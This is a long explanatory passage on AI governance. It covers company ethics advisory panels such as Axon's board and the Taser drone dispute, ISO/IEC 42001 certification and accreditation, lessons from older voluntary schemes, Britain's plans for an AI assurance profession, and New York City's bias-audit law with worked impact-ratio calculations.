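Meeting time is also scarce. Axon's staff filled much of the early meetings with presentations, partly because they were trying hard to keep their promise of disclosure, which left the board little time for discussion. Axon then began sending briefings and short videos in advance, and the board set up a subcommittee that could talk by phone between meetings. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, took over the agendas and drafting, and Axon gave it $20,000 towards its costs. This was money well spent, because whoever drafts the agenda largely decides what a panel discusses. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, also sat on the board.

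### Terms to settle before the first meeting

A well-chosen and well-funded panel can still be useless if the company consults it too late. The Axon AI Ethics Board found that it had to see ideas as early as possible, preferably before design work began, because later changes become too expensive for the company to accept. In one case, it learned that a product was in development shortly before the meeting to discuss it. A promise to consult "early" is too vague to enforce. The panel's terms could instead require that no project of a listed kind gets a development budget until the panel has had a written description and a month to comment.

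The company may also ask the panel too narrow a question. Suppose the CV vendor asks its panel how to word the notice telling applicants that software will rank them. The panel improves the wording, and the vendor tells customers that an ethics panel has reviewed its product, even though nobody asked the panel whether the software should score recorded interviews for enthusiasm. To prevent this, the terms should let the panel add items to its own agenda and require any public mention of its advice to state what the panel considered. Axon's board offered unsolicited advice, which led the company to begin training its employees about implicit bias.

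The right to publish is the most awkward term to negotiate. Axon's board members signed non-disclosure agreements, which had put off some of the campaigners who declined to join. Members could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not one that never reached production. They thought this a fair exchange for candid answers, and said that Axon had never refused a request for information. But under such terms, the products a panel talks the company out of may stay secret, even though they are its greatest successes. The company also controls when its advisers may speak, because it chooses when to announce a product. A better clause would let the panel publish its advice after a fixed period, say six months, with trade secrets removed.

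Finally, the company should have to respond to the panel's recommendations. Axon's board had to ask the company to respond publicly to its first report. The panel's terms could require a written reply to each recommendation within 60 days, stating whether the company accepts it, why, and who will carry it out. The company would still make every decision, so one that refuses this requirement probably doesn't plan to take much notice of the advice.

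### Google's council, 2019

Google wanted its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions raised by its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members and promised that the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, and that a summary of the discussions would be published. On 4 April, little more than a week after the announcement, Google added a note to the same page saying it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

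The immediate cause was a dispute over the panel's membership. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected a dozen experts' views of what had gone wrong. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, criticised Google for not telling members who else would serve. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google had never explained how it chose the members, and doubted that four meetings a year could affect such fast-changing products.

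A formation committee and published selection criteria might have spared Google the controversy, or at least brought it on before the announcement, but they would not have given the council any power. If the council had survived, it would still have met once a quarter, with no stated right to see a product before release and no promise that Google would respond to its advice.

### Axon and face recognition, 2019

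Axon's board took up face recognition because some people were already discussing its use on body cameras. The board would describe a specific use, weigh the likely benefits and costs, and then ask whether a design change would improve the balance. A use with no meaningful benefit could fail before the board discussed its costs.

The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". It set conditions for reconsidering. The software would have to be far more accurate, and equally accurate across races, genders and other groups. There would have to be evidence of a benefit, and no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. The board also asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces against a database. Axon announced that it would not add face recognition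 to its cameras.

This is the best-known success of any AI ethics panel, and the board deserves some of the credit, but there are two reasons for caution. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, so following the advice meant giving up only a possible future product. The law also seemed likely to change. The ACLU of Northern California noted in *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* that California's legislature was then considering a bill to ban the technology on police body cameras, and that Massachusetts was considering a halt to government use. A company that expected a ban might have made the same announcement without any panel. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the California bill, welcomed the review but noted that Axon had left itself free to add face recognition later.

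The board had other effects that are harder to attribute to the threat of a law. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The Record reports that Axon also changed how it deployed licence plate scanners after the board raised concerns. The first claim comes from board members with an interest in showing that they had influence, although they were resigning and had little reason to flatter the company.

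### The Taser drone, 2022

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) gives the account of the board members who later resigned. The board spent more than a year on the proposal. With Axon's consent, it considered only the case it found most persuasive, in which an officer facing an armed person would otherwise use a gun. American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. Officers often can't safely use a Taser against an armed person because it reaches 25 feet at most.

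The members first designed the safest pilot they could. A supervisor would have to confirm that firing was lawful before the weapon unlocked, elected legislators would have to authorise its use, and Axon would be able to disable the drones of any police force that misused them. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce violence, which found mixed evidence. In Chicago, officers equipped with Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not fire their guns less often.

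In May 2022, the board voted on whether the pilot should go ahead, assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. Four members voted yes because they thought the chance to prevent killings justified a trial in a few cities. The eight who voted no accepted that Axon was willing to build the safeguards but did not believe that American police would follow them. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. In Florida alone, about 1,100 of the officers working in any given year had been fired by another force.

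Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones might wait in school ceilings until a remote operator, guided by a network of cameras, flew them at the attacker. The board had never evaluated this use, and Axon told its members about the plan only shortly before announcing it. They begged the company to hold back. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon then said it was pausing the project.

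The narrow question had allowed a careful discussion, but it left the board without considered advice on schools when it needed some. The board could have attached a condition that Axon consult it before any wider use, although Axon had already promised to consult the board and, in the members' view, broke that promise. Axon had agreed to a public report, and its announcement freed the members to discuss what it had disclosed. If the company had carried on without an announcement, their agreements would have kept them silent for longer.

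Axon went ahead despite its ethics board's vote, but the resignations held it back, at least for a while. A panel can use resignation this way only once. By January 2023 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, was trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to support Taser-armed drones. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) also reports that the company later bought a maker of military drones.

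### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

In late 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council to give feedback on a limited number of products. The council had 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. In December 2025 the company returned to face recognition with a trial by the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with watch lists of roughly 7,000 people who faced serious warrants or whom the police had flagged as dangerous. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed afterwards.

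Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become significantly more accurate. He said Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council but did not say what those insights were, so an outsider can't tell whether the council approved, objected or asked for changes. Smith presented the 2019 pause as proof of Axon's restraint and did not mention the board that had recommended it.

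The trial can be judged against the 2019 board's conditions. On accuracy, Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) reports that Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can affect results more for darker-skinned people. Friedman, the board's former chair, said that Axon should publish its evaluations. The benefits were still unknown, but finding them out was one purpose of the trial and a fair reason to hold it. There was little democratic process. Edmonton's police commission had looked at the plan in September and raised no objection, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the required assessment only on the day of the public announcement. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports her view that the police needed her approval first, though the police said they didn't.

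Later news of the trial is patchy. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes documents obtained by CBC News, which named Corsight as the supplier that Axon had declined to identify. A fault had stopped the matching for a week, and the police had asked for three more weeks. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported in April that the commissioner was still reviewing the project. The commission's chair expected the police to produce a report before taking any further action. Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among the features of its next body camera when it announced the device in October, though it advertised 25 times the processing power for present and future AI tools.

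Axon followed the 2019 advice for about six years, then chose when and where to depart from it. That may still be a worthwhile result from a few meetings. The case also suggests that conditional advice needs someone with the right to decide whether the conditions have been met, and Axon's first board no longer existed to do that.

### OpenAI's council and the shelved adult mode

OpenAI consults an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of outside specialists. In January 2026 the council's members reportedly all opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. OpenAI shelved the feature in March. By then employees and investors had also objected, and the company had encountered technical problems.

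The council can't clearly be credited with this outcome, because any of the other pressures might have been enough. OpenAI evidently did not drop the plan as soon as it heard the advice, which suggests that the advice alone was not decisive. But a unanimous panel may have given staff and investors a respectable reason to object, in which case it influenced the decision indirectly. The order of events doesn't show which account is right. A dated, written reply to the council, with reasons, would have helped by showing what OpenAI intended to do before the other problems piled up. The safest conclusion is that the council was one of several objectors and that, because of the technical trouble, OpenAI had less to lose by agreeing with them.

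### Binding rulings at Meta

Meta has gone further than the others by agreeing in advance to follow its Oversight Board's decisions. If the board decides that a deleted post should go back up, Meta has promised to restore it. No law required this promise, which Meta made through the trust and contracts described above. Meta also appointed the trustees.

The board also makes recommendations about Meta's general policies, which the company may decline. The board's binding rulings decide only what happens to a particular piece of content, so Meta keeps control over the underlying policies, where a change could affect millions of users.

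The recommendations are therefore a better measure of the board's influence, but the share that a company "implements" depends heavily on who counts. Suppose a company has received 100 recommendations. It has published proof of carrying out 40, says without proof that it has carried out another 25, describes 15 as things it already did, and has declined 20. The company could report that it has acted on 80%, while a sceptical panel that counted only the proven changes could report 40%. Neither figure would distinguish a minor change, such as a corrected translation, from a major one, such as a rewritten policy. To interpret such a percentage, a reader needs to know whether the company or the panel did the counting, whether the counter saw evidence, and what happened to the few expensive recommendations.

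### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of company ethics panels often accuse them of "ethics washing", using the appearance of ethical scrutiny for public relations or to fend off regulation. This can happen even when the members are sincere, because a panel of respected and sincere people makes better publicity. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who contributed to MIT Technology Review's collection, thought that a board needed real institutional powers and had to be accountable itself, or it could lend respectability to whatever the company wanted. Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology, went further and could not imagine any panel's advice preventing a company from doing what the market demands.

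The argument for a panel is that laws and standards arrive late, so someone has to raise questions before there are rules about them. A panel can do this early in a product's design, when changes cost little. The members who left Axon's board also said that serving on it had shown them what police suppliers were thinking of building next, which helped them inform legislators and the public.

Axon's record partly supports the reply. In 2019 the board objected to face recognition in body cameras when California had no ban on it and the company had no such product. In 2022 the board raised questions about armed police drones that no standard covered, and its report includes a detailed list of safeguards that legislators could adopt. Greenfield's prediction looks too strong, since Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for years even though some police forces wanted it.

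The same record also supports the critics. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that companies welcome ethics as the daily work of reducing harm, but fear it as a judgement on whether a product should exist. This fits Axon's behaviour in 2022 fairly well, since the company was ready to accept the board's safeguards but went ahead when the board said no. In 2025 it still cited its 2019 pause as a credential while moving on from the advice behind that pause.

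Google's council is weaker evidence for either side because it ended so soon. Its vague terms fit the charge that it was meant for show, but a company that cared only about its image would presumably have managed the announcement better. Employees influenced Google more in that week than the council ever did, and staff were also among those who objected at OpenAI. After Google's failure, Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University argued that companies need empowered opponents more than friendly advisers, whose main job is never ethics. Advisers and opponents can work together if the opponents can read the advice.

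Ethics washing is hard to prove from outside, because a company that follows its panel's advice may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. Disagreements reveal more, so a customer or journalist could ask which panel recommendation the company last rejected and what reasons it gave the panel at the time.

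## Obtaining and reading a voluntary certificate

A company that wants to show customers more than its own panel's advice can apply for a certificate. The main certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to develop, supply or use AI. The standard requires a company to decide who is responsible for its AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, check that they work and correct what doesn't. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or a fairness threshold.

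A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers by adding AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for anyone who certifies management systems. The account below follows NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), an Indian accreditation body's checklist of the clauses in both standards.

### From application to renewal

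Suppose the invented vendor now sells two products, the software that ranks CVs and a tool that scores recorded interviews, and applies for a certificate covering only the first. It may do this, but the certifier must make sure the scope covers every significant process and risk relevant to the ranking software. If the software runs on another company's servers, the vendor's risk assessment must address that. The vendor also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves others out. It must tell the certifier whether a consultant helped set up the system and, if so, who.

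Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the vendor will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait until the vendor grants access. Few ethics panels have that much leverage. But the certifier decides what counts as adequate, and it has a reason to be lenient because the vendor is its customer.

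The audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a review of the vendor's policies, risk assessment and planned controls, after which the auditors report on whether the vendor is ready for stage 2 and what might go wrong there. In stage 2 they check whether the vendor does what its documents describe, by interviewing staff, watching them work and sampling records. If the vendor's policy calls for a fairness test before each new version of the ranking, the auditors might pick three of last year's releases and ask for the results, but they don't have to run the test themselves.

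A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity, and the auditors must tie each one to a specific clause and to evidence. One missing test result out of three would probably be a minor nonconformity. If nobody had run the test all year, the nonconformity would be major, because the system would not be working as intended. The vendor must find the cause and the remedy. The auditors may not suggest either, since they would later be judging their own advice.

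Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that every major nonconformity has been corrected and accept a plan for correcting each minor one. If it can't verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, the auditors have to repeat that stage. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year, except in the renewal year, and the first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These visits needn't cover the whole system, but they always include complaints, recent changes and progress on old nonconformities. Renewal requires an audit of the whole system before the certificate expires. Between audits, the vendor must promptly report major changes to the system, and the certifier may visit at short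 notice to investigate a complaint. A vendor that releases a new model every month could still release a dozen between visits.

The certifier must suspend the certificate if the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the certifier visit. Suspensions rarely last more than six months. If the vendor hasn't fixed the problem by the deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

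The fee depends largely on how long the auditors spend. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts it for other factors. Under the usual rules for older management standards, a surveillance visit takes about a third as long as the first audit, and renewal about two-thirds. If AI audits follow the same pattern, a vendor whose first audit took nine auditor days would need 21 over the full cycle: nine at the start, three for each of two surveillance visits, and six for renewal. An applicant should therefore ask for a price for the whole cycle. Preparation by the applicant's own staff is a separate expense and may well cost more than the audits.

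### Who checks the certifier

A certifier can issue certificates without being accredited, so a buyer needs to know whether anyone has checked the certifier. An accreditation body checks certifiers for a particular standard. Early in NABCB's process, the certifier fills in a checklist by writing beside each clause which of its procedures satisfies it, and NABCB's assessors mark each answer yes or no. Accreditation bodies answer to an international association, whose members recognise one another's work. For many years this was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which closed on 1 January 2026. Its archived website directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

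Accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is new in Britain. UKAS, the national accreditation body, ran a pilot for the standard and then accredited BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported the accreditation in January. Another certifier, LRQA, has since announced that it also has UKAS accreditation.

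To prevent conflicts of interest, ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. The certifier may not contract the certification audit out to another firm. It must also hold insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, to cover losses from its own failings.

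The rules on competence are looser. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' work in IT or data protection, a year's experience related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Within the past five years, they must also have spent ten days auditing management systems or taken part in three such audits. These audits need not have concerned AI. Because few people have experience of AI audits, audit team leaders may count information-security audits instead for up to two years after 2025. Much of the current set of certificates will therefore rest on the judgement of people who learned auditing in another field. They may be better at spotting a missing approval than a badly chosen fairness test.

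The client still chooses and pays the certifier, though accreditation raises the chance that someone will catch a lenient one. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who proposed the three grades of independence, also point out that ISO/IEC 42006 covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's AI tools share a model with the audited system or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

### Reading the certificate

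The vendor sends a prospective customer its certificate. These are the parts to look at, with invented details.

| Part of the certificate | The vendor's entry | What the customer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and support of CV-ranking software, Leeds office | Compare it with the product on offer. The interview-scoring tool is outside it. |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Make sure that it isn't a certificate for something else, such as information security. |
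| Statement of applicability | Version 3 | Ask for version 3 and see which controls the vendor left out, and why. |
| Certifier and accreditation mark | A certifier's name, with an accreditation body's symbol | Look up the certifier with the accreditation body, and check that its accreditation extends to ISO/IEC 42001. |
| Dates | Granted 2 March 2026, expires 1 March 2029 | Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid. A suspended one looks the same on paper. |

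On request, the certifier must give a certificate's status and scope, as well as the certified company's name and location, though it may restrict some of this for reasons such as security. Nearly everything else is confidential, including the audit report. The company can release the report, and a large customer could make that a condition of the contract. Outsiders can also complain to the certifier about the company, and the certifier must then consider whether the company's management system is working.

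A customer can learn very little from a certificate about how the model behaves. The vendor could hold a valid certificate while employers who interviewed only the top tenth of its ranking selected far fewer women than men, as in the earlier example. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the vendor has achieved the objectives of its management system, but the vendor sets those objectives. If its target was for women to be ranked in the top half at no less than 90% of the men's rate, it met that target. A careful auditor might ask why the risk assessment ignored employers who interview fewer people, and could record a nonconformity, but the certificate would look the same if a less careful auditor never raised the question. The customer should ask to see the vendor's targets.

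A certificate also does not show that the vendor obeys the law. The auditors need to know the legal obligations that apply to AI, but under a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 their work "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A sales page that advertises "ISO 42001-certified CV-ranking software" therefore misuses the certificate, and the certifier is supposed to act on that.

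### Examining the product instead

Some schemes assess the product itself. IEEE, the international engineers' association, runs one called CertifAIEd, in which assessors examine an AI product against criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, adapted to the product's use and risks. IEEE also certifies individual people under the same name, so a customer needs to check whether a supplier's certificate belongs to the product or to a member of staff. BSI sells a testing service that assesses a system's algorithms, models and datasets. The UK government has suggested that certification could one day build on the standard BSI uses to measure bias.

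Singapore's AI Verify is a free software toolkit that a company can run on its own model to measure properties such as fairness and robustness. The company also answers questions about its procedures, and the software puts everything into a report. The toolkit sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. If the vendor runs the tests, the report is a first-party claim, even if the name on it looks official. An outside tester could use the same tools, and in February 2025 the foundation behind AI Verify began a pilot that paired outside assurance providers with organisations using generative AI.

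A toolkit can also measure the wrong thing. The UK government cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

A product test has a fair chance of catching the vendor's problem if someone thinks to test the top tenth. But the result applies to one version of the software, and the next update may change it. A management certificate remains valid after an update because it covers the routine for testing updates, not the outcome of any one test. A customer buying something important would want both, and ISO (2025) allows a product scheme to draw on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

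### Why companies apply

Suppliers probably seek voluntary certification mainly because of their customers. Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so their purchasing departments have to judge suppliers they can't inspect, and they can ask those suppliers for a certificate. techUK also describes insurers taking a company's assurance practices into account when they decide on cover.

Companies may also seek certification for legal protection, though this benefit is less certain. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. The state later postponed the law, so a company should check the current text before relying on this defence. In the European Union, products that follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the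 law, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of those standards.

A company could have any of these motives even if the certificate improved nothing. If certified companies have better records than others, the scheme may have improved them, or better companies may have been more likely to join.

Some invented figures show how to separate a certificate's effect from differences that existed before it. Suppose certified vendors average four serious faults a year and uncertified vendors average ten, a difference of six. Suppose also that before anyone had a certificate, the future holders averaged six faults and the others eleven, a difference of five. The holders have since improved by two and the others by one, so the certificate accounts for at most one fault a year. Its effect may be even smaller, because a company might apply just after hiring a capable manager who would have reduced its faults anyway.

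Whether certification improves companies or only attracts good ones may not matter to customers, who can use the certificate to identify good companies either way, but it matters a great deal to a government considering making certificates compulsory. If the scheme works only by attracting good companies, forcing the rest to join will not improve them, and customers will no longer be able to use the certificate to tell which companies are good.

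Selection can also work the other way, if the companies keenest on a certificate are those with the most to cover up.

### What happened in older schemes

Something like this happened with online privacy seals. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that their privacy practices could be trusted, and relied heavily on what the sites told it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's list of sealed sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for spam, spyware and similar abuses. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites in the sample. Sealed sites were still worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the gap was not simply because seals were more common among businesses with more opportunity to misbehave. Sites with a rival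 seal from BBBOnLine, which had stricter requirements, were slightly better than average.

Edelman's comparison covers a single point in time, so it shows which sites held TRUSTe's seal but not how holding it affected them. Still, it means that a visitor who trusted a site because of the seal was mistaken. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out its promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and the company settled.

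The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a more serious scheme, a few years after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, in India. It committed members to codes of good environmental and safety management. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. It compared the toxic emissions each plant reported to the government, weighted by toxicity, with those of plants of similar size and type, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for firms' choice of whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the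 scheme.

It isn't clear why a promise to pollute less should lead to more pollution. Membership may have led neighbours and regulators to put less pressure on firms. In its early years the scheme did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel members that ignored the codes, so a firm could benefit from the scheme's reputation while leaving others to pay for compliance. The association made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s.

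ISO 14001, the management system standard for environmental protection, did better. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) covers more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) covers about 3,700 and found that joining improved compliance with environmental law. To account for selection, Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's earlier record and modelled its decision to join separately from the effect of joining. No such method can rule out selection entirely, because managers may know things about their facility's future that the data don't include.

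The "weak sword" in the title refers to ISO 14001's mild enforcement. It has outside auditors, but the public does not see their reports, and the worst penalty is losing the certificate. This evidence suggests that even mild enforcement made some difference.

Outside checks seem the most likely reason for the contrast, since the two schemes with poor results had few or none. But three schemes are too few to isolate a cause, and they differ in industry, period and measure of success. The Gujarat audits also complicate this explanation, since the reports were false despite outside auditors and much harsher penalties. One difference is that Gujarat's plants had to be audited and mostly wanted the document, whereas at least some companies that volunteered for ISO 14001 presumably wanted a working system.

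ISO/IEC 42001 most resembles ISO 14001. Both use outside auditors and confidential reports, and the final penalty in both is loss of the certificate, so there is some reason to expect a modest benefit from ISO/IEC 42001. But there are two reasons to expect less. American factories already had an environmental regulator and had to report their emissions, so an improved management system had clear targets, while most AI companies have no equivalent. And as more customers insist on a certificate, more applicants will be companies that want only the document, which would make the scheme more like Gujarat's.

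No comparable study of AI certification appears to exist. ISO/IEC 42001 has been available for three years, so the earliest holders are only now approaching their first renewal. A researcher would also need a measure of harm that both certified and uncertified companies report, as American factories report their emissions.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

If a certificate is only as good as the auditor's judgement, it makes sense to raise the standard of auditors. The UK government chose this approach in its September 2025 roadmap, after considering whether to certify or register the people who do assurance work, certify their methods, or accredit their firms. The plan does not include certifying AI products.

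The government thought it too early to certify methods. Good practice is still changing, assurance firms tailor their work to each client, and a certificate might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification might also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided against it because of the cost. There were also too few standards against which to accredit firms. These are good reasons to wait, but they apply almost as strongly to certifying people, since it is hard to examine someone in a method that nobody has agreed on. To deal with this, the government plans to settle the required skills first and leave the certificates until later.

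The consortium that is supposed to do the work was not announced until June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. UKAS and BSI have relevant expertise but also a financial interest in the result, because UKAS charges for accreditation and BSI sells certification. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium is to produce three things in its first year: a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework, and a statement of what information assurers need from their clients. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow. AI auditing is likely to be the first specialism to get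 a professional certificate.

techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a meeting in late September, describes the code, the skills framework and the work on information as still under way. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods to applicants in the spring, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". One new institution had started work, the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make test results from different assurers comparable.

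Until a register of auditors exists, a customer can at least ask the vendor who audited it. The certifier has to give the vendor the auditors' names and, on request, their backgrounds.

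## Carrying out a legally required bias audit in New York City

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

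The employer or employment agency that uses the tool is responsible for the bias audit, even if the vendor arranges it.

### Deciding whether the law covers a tool

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

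Suppose two employers buy the invented vendor's CV-ranking software. One interviews the top tenth of the ranking and considers nothing else, so the law applies. The other gives the ranking 30% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35% and years of experience 35%. As long as the ranking never overrules the other two factors, the law does not apply to the second employer, even though the software is the same and may disadvantage the same people.

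Employers make this judgement themselves, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. An employer that wants to judge honestly should look at what its recruiters do as well as its written policy. A recruiter who receives 200 applications and opens only the top 20 is relying on the ranking, whatever the official weights are.

According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs associated with such an office. It also covers employment agencies in the city. The law applies to screening at any stage, not just the final decision. But it doesn't cover an employer's use of software to search a database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

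### Engaging an auditor

The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement and must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer, the agency or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in any of them. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, since the city lets a vendor have its own product audited.

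DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its definition of an independent auditor would stop the vendor from hiring the consultant who helped design its ranking, but the vendor could still choose the most accommodating of five firms, pay it, and replace it the next year. The city has not adopted random assignment or any of the other remedies for client payment described earlier. An employer that relies on a vendor's audit should therefore ask how the vendor chose the auditor and whether it has changed auditors recently.

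### Choosing the data

The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. The records may come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. An employer may rely on an audit that uses several employers' data only if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before.

Auditors can use test data, which means anything other than historical data, only when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. An employer with three years of adequate records can't choose test data because the results look better. DCWP hasn't defined "statistically significant" and leaves it to the auditor. It also hasn't set any standard for the test data, which could presumably be a batch of invented CVs, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used it and where it came from.

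Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor isn't allowed to guess, for instance by inferring sex from first names. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the ratios and reports how many there were. One of DCWP's worked examples has 250 of them and roughly 2,600 applicants whose details are known. If most applicants didn't state these details, the ratios would describe only the minority who did and would deserve much less weight.

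### Calculating the ratios

The calculation itself needs little more than division. Where a tool selects candidates, the auditor works out a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = candidates in the group who move forward ÷ all candidates in the group

The impact ratio then compares each group with the one that did best:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

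If 300 of 1,000 men pass, their selection rate is 30%. If 180 of 800 women pass, theirs is 22.5%. The men have the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1. The women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75.

The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, because an average can hide differences between subgroups. In DCWP's example, women overall have a ratio of 0.979, which is close to 1, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 when compared with white men, who have the highest rate of any combined group at 52.2%.

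That figure is based on 17 women, of whom seven were selected. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for tiny groups can change so much with a single result, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and rate. This exception is statistically sensible, but Wright and colleagues found that published audits used it to omit 20% of impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

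The number of applicants also matters when the groups are larger. A ratio of 0.75 could come from 30 of 100 men and 18 of 80 women. If the tool treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four. With ten times as many people, as in the example above, that would happen less than one time in a thousand. The rules don't require the auditor to report how likely it is that chance produced such a gap, but the summary must give the number of applicants, so a reader who knows some statistics can work it out.

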